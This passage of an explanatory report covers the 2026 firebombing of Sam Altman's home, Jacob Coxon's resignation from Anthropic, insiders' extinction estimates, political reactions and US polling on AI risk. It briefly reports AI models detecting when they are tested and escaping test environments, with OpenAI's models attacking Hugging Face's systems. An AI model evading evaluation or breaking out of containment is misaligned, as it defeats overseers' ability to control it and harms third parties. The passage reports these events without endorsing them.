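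There is good evidence that he had been reading and talking about extinction for some time. He joined PauseAI's Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there. PauseAI says none explicitly called for violence, though its moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." According to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’*, he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. KRDO reports that in an exchange with the hosts of the podcast *The Last Invention*, he brought up "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing a health insurance executive. Posts on a Substack account in his name had also discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

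His mental health makes his motive harder to judge. At a hearing on 8 July, his lawyer said that he had been in acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that his diagnosis would qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant gets treatment instead of a trial, but that the defence was not seeking it for now.

He pleaded not guilty in May to state charges that include attempted murder, and also faces federal charges. He could be sentenced to 19 years to life on the state charges and up to 30 more years on the federal ones (The Next Web, 2026). His lawyers call the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). Police have also looked for a possible accomplice, a young woman who phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential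 Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). In July the judge scheduled the preliminary hearing, which tests whether the evidence justifies a trial, for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court*, 2026).

Two shootings that spring often appear in the same news stories. Someone fired at Altman's home two days after the firebombing, but the authorities have tied only the firebombing to hatred of AI. A week earlier, someone fired 13 shots at the house of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note reading "No data centers". Local opponents of data centres mostly complain about noise and electricity bills, so that shooting is weak evidence of fear of extinction.

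### Did the warnings contribute?

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said a week later that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". He complained about both "doomers" with a dark view of humanity and people who promise that everyone will soon live in a beach house (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*). Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, went further and called the attack "the logical outcome" of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Altman wrote that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives", but he was referring to a critical *New Yorker* profile of himself, according to Mother Jones' *After the Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). He also wrote that fear of AI was justified.

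The advocates condemned the attack at once. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), Anthony Aguirre called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that everyone, including Altman, deserves to be safe. The group denied that the suspect had ever been one of its activists, and argued that more people might act alone if they had no peaceful ways to act on their fears.

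Others pointed out that AI executives had been issuing the same warnings for years. Gizmodo observed that the people now asking everyone to calm down had used the danger as a sales pitch. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't answer Lehane, because a warning could inspire violence no matter who gave it.

Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, separates moral responsibility from causation, which the argument had confused. He holds that speakers are not morally responsible for crimes they neither encouraged nor intended, but that certain kinds of speech can still make such crimes more likely, and that a conscientious speaker would want to know this. He applies the same reasoning to the industry. If Yudkowsky's arguments helped push the attacker to act, seeing rich people block regulation might have done so too. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $50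 million to the political fund Leading the Future.

On the evidence so far, ideas about extinction probably shaped his choice of target. Whether he would have attacked someone else without them is unknown, and his illness makes it harder to tell. Millions of people have heard the same warnings and attacked nobody, so the effect is rare, but even one murder would have been terrible. How much of this risk a warning justifies depends largely on whether the warning is true, so people who disagree about the danger from AI will disagree about this too.

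Agustín Covarrubias helps run Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer, in *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), that the safety community was not to blame, but that people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for a justification of extreme acts. He wanted the movement to keep working to prevent this.

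### Should believers logically turn to violence?

Others take the rarity of violence as a sign that AI researchers can't sincerely expect extinction. Goedecke describes readers who felt that anyone who did would be "bombing datacenters instead of posting on Twitter". They reasoned that if AI were likely to kill eight billion people, almost anything that might prevent it would be justified.

This leaves out the premise that violence would make extinction less likely. Goedecke replies that nobody can bomb every data centre in the world. Killing one chief executive would leave his company's models, chips and staff in place, and its competitors would carry on. Goedecke adds that many believers would rather help build an aligned superintelligence, which they think could save humanity.

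Violence could also make extinction more likely by discrediting the people trying to prevent it. Suppose an attack has some tiny chance of slowing AI down, which raises humanity's chance of survival by 0.001 percentage points, but the backlash against safety advocates lowers it by 0.01 points. In expected lives, that is

0.00001 × 8 billion − 0.0001 × 8 billion = 80,000 − 800,000 = −720,000

The figures are invented, but the number of lives at stake multiplies both the benefit and the harm, so a larger number can't make a counterproductive act a good one.

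There are signs of such a backlash. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, was flying to Washington to prepare a peaceful demonstration and meet members of Congress when the attack happened. She told Fortune that when she landed, people were asking her about the firebombing. But the attack did not repel everyone. Angelo found many comments on Instagram and TikTok cheering the attacker on, though comments are a poor sample of public opinion, and online approval is far from enough to secure a treaty.

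An argument from consequences alone is also a weak safeguard, because someone convinced that an attack would work can use the same reasoning to justify it. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Mowshowitz says that violence is ineffective and that nothing hurts a cause more, but also that it "would be immoral even if it were effective". Most people already accept limits of this kind, and someone who thinks extinction is likely can still refuse to murder anyone.

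The hardest case for this reply is the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, which would allow governments to bomb data centres. They accept force, but only from governments enforcing a public rule. Such a rule could stop every developer at once, and a country would know in advance how to avoid an attack. An individual with a petrol bomb can't stop every developer or give that assurance. People may reasonably think the treaty reckless, particularly if it risks nuclear war, but supporting it doesn't commit anyone to private violence, just as supporting the police doesn't commit anyone to vigilantism.

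## Resignations and warnings from inside the AI companies

People who think their own employer could end up killing everyone can resign and say why, a form of protest outsiders don't have. Safety researchers had been doing this for two years when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X on the evening of 8 September 2026. By the next day his posts had more than 100 million views, far more than any earlier resignation had drawn.

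### What Coxon wrote

Coxon had spent about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. He worked first at OpenAI, where his projects included GPT-4o, and then for about four months at Anthropic. In seven posts he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He said that executives chose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he heard the same people express fear in private.

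Coxon thought the two companies were failing in different ways. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were trying to get there first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), he also wrote that nobody should start the final stage from "a private company's Slack", and that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

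In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected competition to make companies cut corners. He also worried that models were becoming harder to monitor, and said they could now detect when someone was testing them.

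Some journalists thought Coxon's warning was too vague to be useful. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that he gave no examples, published no emails and proposed no legislation. She quotes another reporter, Ian Krietzberg, as saying that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, because he revealed nothing secret about what they did. The complaint about legislation is a little unfair, since Coxon had raised the idea of a temporary ban. No one can produce documents proving that a future system will kill people, but Coxon also claimed that executives are already more frightened than they admit, and he could have supported that with names or messages.

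### The colleagues who backed him

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" In the same post, reported in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he personally put the chance at over 10% within the next decade. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

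Hubinger soon added that, according to Anthropic's risk report, today's models have little chance of gaining that kind of power. *‘Gambling with our lives’*, by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, mentions this clarification but misreports his estimate as "under 10%".

The two men gave different deadlines, which much of the coverage blurred. Coxon's "end of the decade" was a little over four years away, and he gave no probability. Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. If his 10% were spread evenly over that time, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 would be

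1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 4.4%

He didn't say how he would spread the risk over the years, and someone who expects superintelligence very soon might put most of it in the early ones.

Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI, wrote in a personal capacity that extinction or something similarly bad could happen within a few years. He said that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. He wrote that the companies kept going because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also said they had no reliable way to align their systems, only methods that "nudge" them towards better behaviour. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

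Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, wrote that she too thought the industry needed to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for "extreme caution" in a blog post two days before Coxon resigned. He was therefore not replying to Coxon, although paddo counts him among those who confirmed the warning.

### Those who disagreed

paddo found nobody senior at either company who said that Coxon was wrong. The disagreement came from outside. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* quotes Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, who called the reaction a "doom loop" and thought that the free market and cooperation with government could reduce the harm. His department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over the military use of its models, so he was hardly neutral. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher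 and frequent critic of the industry, took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone.

The computer scientist Cal Newport made a more technical objection in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He explains that an AI agent is an ordinary program that prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, and repeats. Millions of programmers use such agents safely. The dangerous ones, he argues, are those that companies equip with hacking tools, release from most restrictions, and leave running unsupervised for days. He wants companies to stop developing that kind, and thinks they would lose almost nothing by stopping. He doesn't believe that such agents could become superintelligent, because the abilities of language models are too uneven.

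AI's recent results in mathematics make Newport's doubt about superintelligence less convincing, though AI's abilities can be both impressive and uneven. He probably also underestimates how much companies would give up under his proposal. A company that wants to automate its own research needs agents that can work unsupervised for days, and both OpenAI and Anthropic hope to use powerful models to find ways to make later ones safe. But Newport and Coxon both want companies to stop some of their most ambitious work, even though they disagree about the risk of extinction.

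### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic said little at first. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks" and had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. When CNN asked for comment, Anthropic referred CNN to Hubinger's second, more reassuring post.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further. On 12 September he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as saying that even an extra year or two, if companies spent it on alignment, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". He told CBS that the industry had lied about the risks for too long. On 13 September he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

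Coxon and Amodei agreed about the danger more than about what to do. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban and didn't want private companies to make the decision. In his essay, Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and proposed that Anthropic set its own pace while outside evaluators watched. paddo concludes that agreeing with Coxon was a way for Amodei to stay in control, but Amodei may have thought a ban wouldn't work. Either way, his reply was good evidence that he took the danger seriously, but it committed him to much less than Coxon wanted.

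### Earlier warnings with smaller audiences

Jan Leike led alignment research at OpenAI until May 2024, when he resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in his February 2026 resignation letter that "the world is in peril". In July 2026, employees of several AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founders of Anthropic and senior researchers at Meta. Totals reported in September ranged from more than 1,100 signatories to about 1,400.

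| Warning | From whom | What it was about | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | head of alignment research at OpenAI | a company neglecting safety | 6.1 million |
| Sharma, February 2026 | head of a safeguards team at Anthropic | many connected crises, including AI | about 1 million |
| Letter, July 2026 | over 1,100 employees | the pace of AI development | no figure reported |
| Coxon, September 2026 | a junior researcher | AI that could kill everyone | 169 million by 13 September |

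The view counts come from paddo and from Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Coxon's first post got about 28 times as many views as Leike's. X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, so one person can account for several of the 169 million views.

The three messages differed a good deal, though Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's. Coxon said plainly that AI could kill everyone, and gave a date. Leike's best-known line is about a company's priorities, and a reader could agree with it without thinking about extinction. Sharma wrote that the danger came "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from a whole series of crises, and cited a book on CosmoErotic Humanism. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* made fun of his four footnotes and the poem at the end. This comparison gives some support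 to MIRI's advice to name the danger, though the three posts also differed in many other ways.

### Why this one spread

An insider's credibility can't be the main explanation. Leike and Sharma were both more senior than Coxon and, unlike him, worked on safety. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, was far better known.

paddo thinks the replies made the difference. When other people resigned, their former colleagues had kept quiet. This time the head of alignment science, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed and gave a number. A reporter could dismiss Coxon as one unhappy employee, but not Hubinger. The timing fits, but it doesn't prove the point, because Hubinger replied so soon that we can't tell how far Coxon's post would have spread without him.

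Lichtenberg puts more weight on existing anger. According to several opinion trackers, most Americans turned against data centres in February and March 2026, just after Sharma resigned. By September, 64% told Reuters/Ipsos that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. People were also anxious about their jobs, so they already had reasons unrelated to superintelligence to distrust AI companies when Coxon gave them another.

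In Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, Coxon himself credits timing, pointing to the models that had recently escaped from their test environments. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced such escapes that summer, about a week apart. In one of them, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face's systems, a break-in that most people can understand more easily than superintelligence.

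The July letter helps test these explanations. Its signatories were insiders, many of them senior, who confirmed one another's concern by signing together. They published it after the public had turned against data centres and after OpenAI's models had escaped, yet it caused far less alarm than the resignation did. Public anger and the support of colleagues were therefore not enough. The most likely reason is that the letter did not say everyone could die, and its request for tools to pace development sounded like a technical matter. The resignation may also have drawn more attention because one person giving up a job and shares makes a better story than a list of names.

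Publicity also helped. Coxon gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive, which it published 18 minutes before his first post, and three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. He then gave a series of interviews. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* expressed suspicion about how this "random guy" came to be on almost every television station. But giving a newspaper a story in advance is common and doesn't usually lead to 169 million views.

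The rest may have been luck. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an **availability cascade**, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and repeat it, so that others hear it more too. A related idea, the information cascade, shows how even sensible people can end up following a crowd. Suppose that people decide one at a time whether to believe a warning, and each has a private hunch that is right 60% of the time. The first two believe it. The third has a hunch that it is false, but the other two outweigh her, so she goes along with them, and everyone after her reasons in the same way. If the warning is false, the chance that the first two will both be fooled is

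0.4 × 0.4 = 16%

A huge crowd may therefore agree because two people guessed wrong. A true warning can spread in the same way, so the number of people who saw or repeated Coxon's post is not evidence for or against what he said.

Coxon's post seems to have spread well beyond people who already cared about AI, judging by its repost rate. Sharma's letter got about 5,000 reposts from a million views, or 0.5%, while Coxon's post got 164,000 from 169 million, or about 0.1%. Viewers were therefore about a fifth as likely to repost Coxon's post, as one would expect if X and the news were showing it to people with no previous interest in AI.

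Hubinger and Marks were describing views they already held, so they weren't caught up in a cascade of this kind. paddo calls what they did a preference cascade, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's term for people admitting to a belief once they see others doing so. The Center for AI Safety had hoped its one-sentence statement in 2023 would have the same effect. The posts by Coxon's colleagues are therefore some evidence of what insiders believe, whereas the 169 million views are mostly evidence about the audience.

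### Were the warnings marketing?

The timing of Hubinger's post looked suspicious because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It had filed confidentially in June, and by September it was preparing a sale that could value it at up to $2 trillion. Axios reports that people widely took the post for either a terrible blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". As in 2023, critics said that talk of extinction advertises the product and invites regulation that favours large companies.

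Coxon fits this theory least well. He accused Anthropic of recklessness and gave up his shares in it. His OpenAI shares are slight evidence for the theory, since OpenAI was also preparing a share sale and might gain from the same kind of hype. But he criticized OpenAI's staff more harshly than Anthropic's, and he wanted a pause that would hurt both companies.

Anthropic also didn't behave like a company running a campaign. Its spokespeople said little and directed CNN to a post that played down the danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), written two days after Coxon's posts, describes the AI companies as "in full panic" about public hostility and says their worst fear is that both parties will rush to slow or stop AI. The warnings made such a rush more likely, so they would have been poor marketing. David Sacks, who chaired the president's council of science advisers, even demanded that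 Anthropic pause its share sale until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

The suspicion is more reasonable for Amodei, because once the warning had spread, he could use it to support Anthropic's long-standing argument that the most careful company should lead. He was probably still sincere, since he had been giving similar warnings for years. Newport, one of the angriest critics, doesn't think the companies are bluffing for money either. He suspects that their leaders see themselves as prophets of a machine god, which would make their fear real even if it were mistaken.

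### What most employees believe

Coxon wrote about "the people building AI", Hubinger wrote "we" and Marks wrote "AI developers". All three made claims about thousands of colleagues, and none gave a count. They may know their own teams well, but people who work on safety mostly talk to each other. Anthropic was founded by people who left OpenAI over safety, and has probably attracted employees with similar fears ever since.

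Coxon's own posts point to a difference between the companies. If OpenAI's staff have not grasped what is at stake, then not all the people building AI earnestly believe it might kill everyone.

The July letter is the closest thing to a count, but like the 2023 statement, it doesn't show what people who didn't sign think. If 10,000 employees could have signed it, for example, 1,400 signatures would leave the views of 86% unknown. Employees could also sign without expecting extinction.

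Public statements may understate the concern. Coxon said that executives are more frightened in private, and Axios reported that the dozens of insiders its journalists spoke to over several months sounded increasingly "spooked". Marks said that senior people are more worried, which may be significant because they see unreleased models first. But people who have devoted their careers to a technology may overestimate its importance.

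Hubinger's estimate is not unusual. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, around four in ten researchers gave a probability of 10% or more, though the survey's questions set a later deadline than his or none, and included disempowerment as well as extinction. An anonymous survey of everyone at the leading companies, with a high response rate, would be much better evidence than a few people's posts.

### Why 10% sounds different outside a laboratory

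Many AI researchers casually discuss their p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing a catastrophe. Axios explains that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent, but to people outside it sounds like a safety report. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to fix it.

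A made-up researcher shows what the number can contain. She has two theories about how superintelligent AI would turn out. She thinks it 20% likely that the first is right, in which case the chance of extinction is 46%. She thinks it 80% likely that the second is right, in which case the chance is only 1%. Her overall estimate is

0.2 × 46% + 0.8 × 1% = 10%

To her, a 10% chance that superintelligence kills everyone mostly means that nobody knows yet. It isn't a known frequency, like an airline's share of late flights. If she learned which theory was right, she would change her estimate to 46% or to 1%. She sees the 10% as a reason to do more research.

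But the uncertainty shouldn't reassure anyone else. Someone who has to board the aircraft faces the same 10% risk whether the figure comes from crash records or from engineers who can't agree. Regulators also expect a manufacturer to show that a new aircraft is safe before it carries passengers, so not knowing is normally a reason to keep it on the ground. People outside the laboratories were right to be alarmed by Hubinger's number, but they would be mistaken to treat it as a measurement or to think he meant the chatbots they already used.

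### What politicians said and did

Members of both parties in Washington reacted quickly. Within about two days Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who usually stresses the need to beat China, called the risk "scary as hell" and said guardrails were needed. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for an AI kill switch, and Representative Lori Trahan pointed to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill to set up oversight of advanced models. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quotes a House Democrat who wanted Congress to act "with urgency". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

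The most ambitious proposal, a ban on superintelligence, came before Coxon's posts. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The warnings gave the two lawmakers a larger audience. Sanders invited senators from both parties to a private briefing on 16 September, with Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra as speakers (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). He and Casar presented the bill on 23 September.

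Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules. It would also tell the government to seek international agreements. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is close to what Coxon and Hubinger fear. The second is AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That is a far lower bar than exceeding the best humans at nearly everything, and a court might decide that some existing models already meet it.

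Critics doubted that Congress would do much. Common Dreams quotes Paul Williams, who runs a policy nonprofit, as saying that the Senate committee responsible for technology had planned no AI hearings for the next four months and was prioritizing a college sports bill. The White House had already moved towards a voluntary review of some models before release and planned to keep the details secret.

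Sacks had demanded that Anthropic pause its share sale, but the company went ahead, and its shares began trading in November. By early December neither the Sanders–Casar ban nor the FRONTIER Act had become law.

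## What the public believes, according to polls

In April 2023, 46% of Americans told the polling company YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. In April 2026 the figure was 45%, even though the one-sentence statement on extinction, a bestselling book, "AI 2027" and videos with millions of views had all come out in between.

We can make this comparison only because YouGov kept asking the same question. Our World in Data points out that this is unusual, since most surveys about AI are run only once. In polls with other questions, the share of worried Americans has ranged from about a quarter to more than three quarters.

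### One question since 2023

YouGov asks people how concerned they are, if at all, about the possibility that "AI will cause the end of the human race on ..."

| When | People asked | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36% |
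| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |
| September 2026 | – | – | – | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

The first poll, by YouGov (2023), came soon after the letter calling for a six-month pause. Two of its earlier questions mentioned AI overtaking human intelligence and the letter's fear of "profound risks", which might have alarmed people before they reached the question about extinction. A week later, YouGov asked again without those questions first, and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. One in ten did, but the total was still 46%.

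Concern had fallen to 43% when YouGov (2023) asked again that November. A year later it reached its low point of 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. The 2025 figures come from YouGov (2025), and the April 2026 figures come from YouGov (2026).

Most of these polls had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of about 4 points. For two of them to differ by more than chance would easily produce, the gap has to be about

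√(3.8² + 4²) ≈ 5.5 points

The fall to 36% and the recovery to 45% are therefore real, while the differences between 43%, 45% and 46% may be noise. Concern may have fallen because the alarm of early 2023 wore off as people got used to chatbots, but the reason is unclear.

The sharpest rise in fear of extinction, from 37% to 43%, came between March and June 2025. It was more likely part of a general turn against AI than an effect of "AI 2027", which was published in those months. Over the same period, the share of Americans who expected AI to be bad for society rose from 40% to 47%, and more people became very concerned about deepfakes and about seeing less of each other in person. A story about an AI takeover is unlikely to have made people worry more about those two things.

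### Who is worried

In the second poll of April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Part of this difference has little to do with AI, since younger people were also more worried about extinction from climate change, asteroids and alien invasion, though not from nuclear weapons or world war.

Using AI doesn't seem to reassure people. In the same poll, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never did. In late 2024, when concern was lowest, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of everyone. Frequent users are probably younger, which could explain some of this. They also like AI more. In June 2025, 51% of people who used it at least weekly expected it to be good for society. People can evidently be enthusiastic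 about AI and still fear where it leads, as many of those who build it do.

### The polls after the September warnings

Several polls followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In a poll for *Politico* between 13 and 15 September, the London firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, gives the remaining answers: 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none. The other 15% didn't answer.

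*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covers the same poll. Its title is based on the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk, but a person can call a risk moderate without being terrified of it. YouGov had asked people in April how they felt about advances in AI, and 23% said they were scared and 54% cautious.

The 17% who said "almost certain" are harder to interpret. If they meant that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, they are more pessimistic than most people who work on the problem. Even at the 2026 summit of AI safety leaders, only about 15% of the published answers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 70% or more. Near-certainty seems unlikely to be as common among ordinary Americans as high estimates are among those leaders. Some of the 17% may have meant only that AI almost certainly *could* destroy humanity, which is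 a much weaker claim.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, has the highest figure for concern. It found that 73% of adults were concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned), while 25% were not concerned.

The third poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Its question comes closest to describing misaligned AI, because nobody tells the AI to do harm. But an AI could harm people without nearly killing everyone.

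Many people distrusted AI leaders but still thought their warnings were sincere. In the *Politico* poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean it, while 26% thought they were marketing their products, as critics have claimed since 2023. Yet 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### People misusing AI, or AI acting alone

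None of these totals shows how many people fear misaligned AI in particular, because people may also have been thinking of deliberate misuse.

Quinnipiac asked people whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent chose humans and 33% chose AI agents, while 2% volunteered that there would be no harm and 12% had no opinion.

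The question asks which danger is worse, so the share of Americans who fear misaligned AI could be higher or lower than a third. Someone could be terrified of both dangers and pick misuse, or be mildly uneasy about both and pick autonomous agents. The answers do show that most of the public does not rank first the danger most specialists have in mind. A team at University College London found something similar when it asked AI researchers to name their biggest worry.

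YouGov's poll of April 2026 gives a fuller picture of how extinction compares with other fears about AI:

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned |
|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% |
| Political propaganda | 56% |
| Loss of privacy | 54% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% |
| Creation of harmful weapons | 44% |
| Reinforcement of social biases | 37% |
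| The end of the human race | 18% |

The first seven come from a list of fifteen, of which each person saw ten. Bias ranked last on that list, yet twice as many people were very concerned about it as about extinction. The loss of human oversight ranked second. People may have been thinking of cases such as an insurance company letting software reject claims, but this worry is at least related to the fear of losing control. It is also far more common than the fear of extinction, so campaigners who want to build on an existing public concern could start with it.

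### Any risk, concerned or likely

The highest and lowest figures don't come from different kinds of people so much as from different questions. In late May and early June 2026 the magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. This is how that result compares with the others:

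| What people said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| There is at least a small risk that AI could destroy humanity | *Politico*, September 2026 | 78% |
| They are concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% |
| The risk is at least moderate | *Politico*, September 2026 | 63% |
| They are concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, April 2026 | 45% |
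| The risk is significant or almost certain | *Politico*, September 2026 | 37% |
| It is likely that AI will make humanity extinct | The Argument, May and June 2026 | 27% |
| It is almost certain | *Politico*, September 2026 | 17% |

Four of the seven figures come from a single poll of 2,064 people, conducted over three days. A journalist could put 78%, 63%, 37% or 17% in a headline, depending on the cutoff they chose.

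Quinnipiac and YouGov both asked about concern, yet their totals are 28 points apart. Some of that may be a real change between April and September, but the wording differs too. "Could potentially threaten" is much weaker than "will cause the end", and a threat to survival may be one that humanity survives. YouGov also got a "not sure" from 18% of people, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's sample gave no view. If we count only people who gave one, YouGov's figure becomes

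45 ÷ (45 + 22 + 16) ≈ 54%

and Quinnipiac's becomes about 74%. So roughly 8 of the 28 points come from how many people were left undecided.

Answers about policy also depend on whether a poll offers middle options. *Politico*'s poll asked people to choose between pausing and continuing development, and 48% chose the pause while 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS also found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. Campaigners for a ban and campaigners for modest regulation can therefore both claim that the public agrees with them.

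### Why concerned doesn't mean probable

When YouGov asks people how concerned they are about extinction, their answers might reflect how bad they think it would be, how likely they think it is, or both. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably answer "very concerned", because everyone they love would die. Someone else might think AI will probably end humanity in ten thousand years and not be concerned at all.

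YouGov's second poll of April 2023 asked people how likely they thought each of nine possible causes of extinction was, and how concerned they were about it. Sixty-two per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that an act of God would wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI the figures were close, with 44% thinking it at least somewhat likely and 46% concerned, although the two groups may not be the same people.

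"Likely" is not much easier to interpret. These are the shares who thought that each of five causes was at least somewhat likely to end humanity:

| Cause | Likely |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70% |
| An act of God | 62% |
| AI | 44% |
| A global inability to have children | 36% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

The five percentages add up to 237%, so the average respondent called 2.4 of the five causes likely. Humanity can end only once, so unless one cause works through another, someone who uses "likely" to mean "more likely than not" can apply the word to at most one of them. Most respondents must have meant something looser, such as "I can imagine it happening", so the 44% who called AI a likely cause can't all have had a p(doom) above 50%.

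A *Yahoo* poll of October 2025 had the same problem. According to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025), more than half of the 1,770 adults polled thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. But 61% also thought it likely that AI would keep improving and never surpass human intelligence, so at least one in ten said both. The two answers are compatible, since an AI could launch people's missiles without being smarter than they are, but probably few respondents had reasoned this way.

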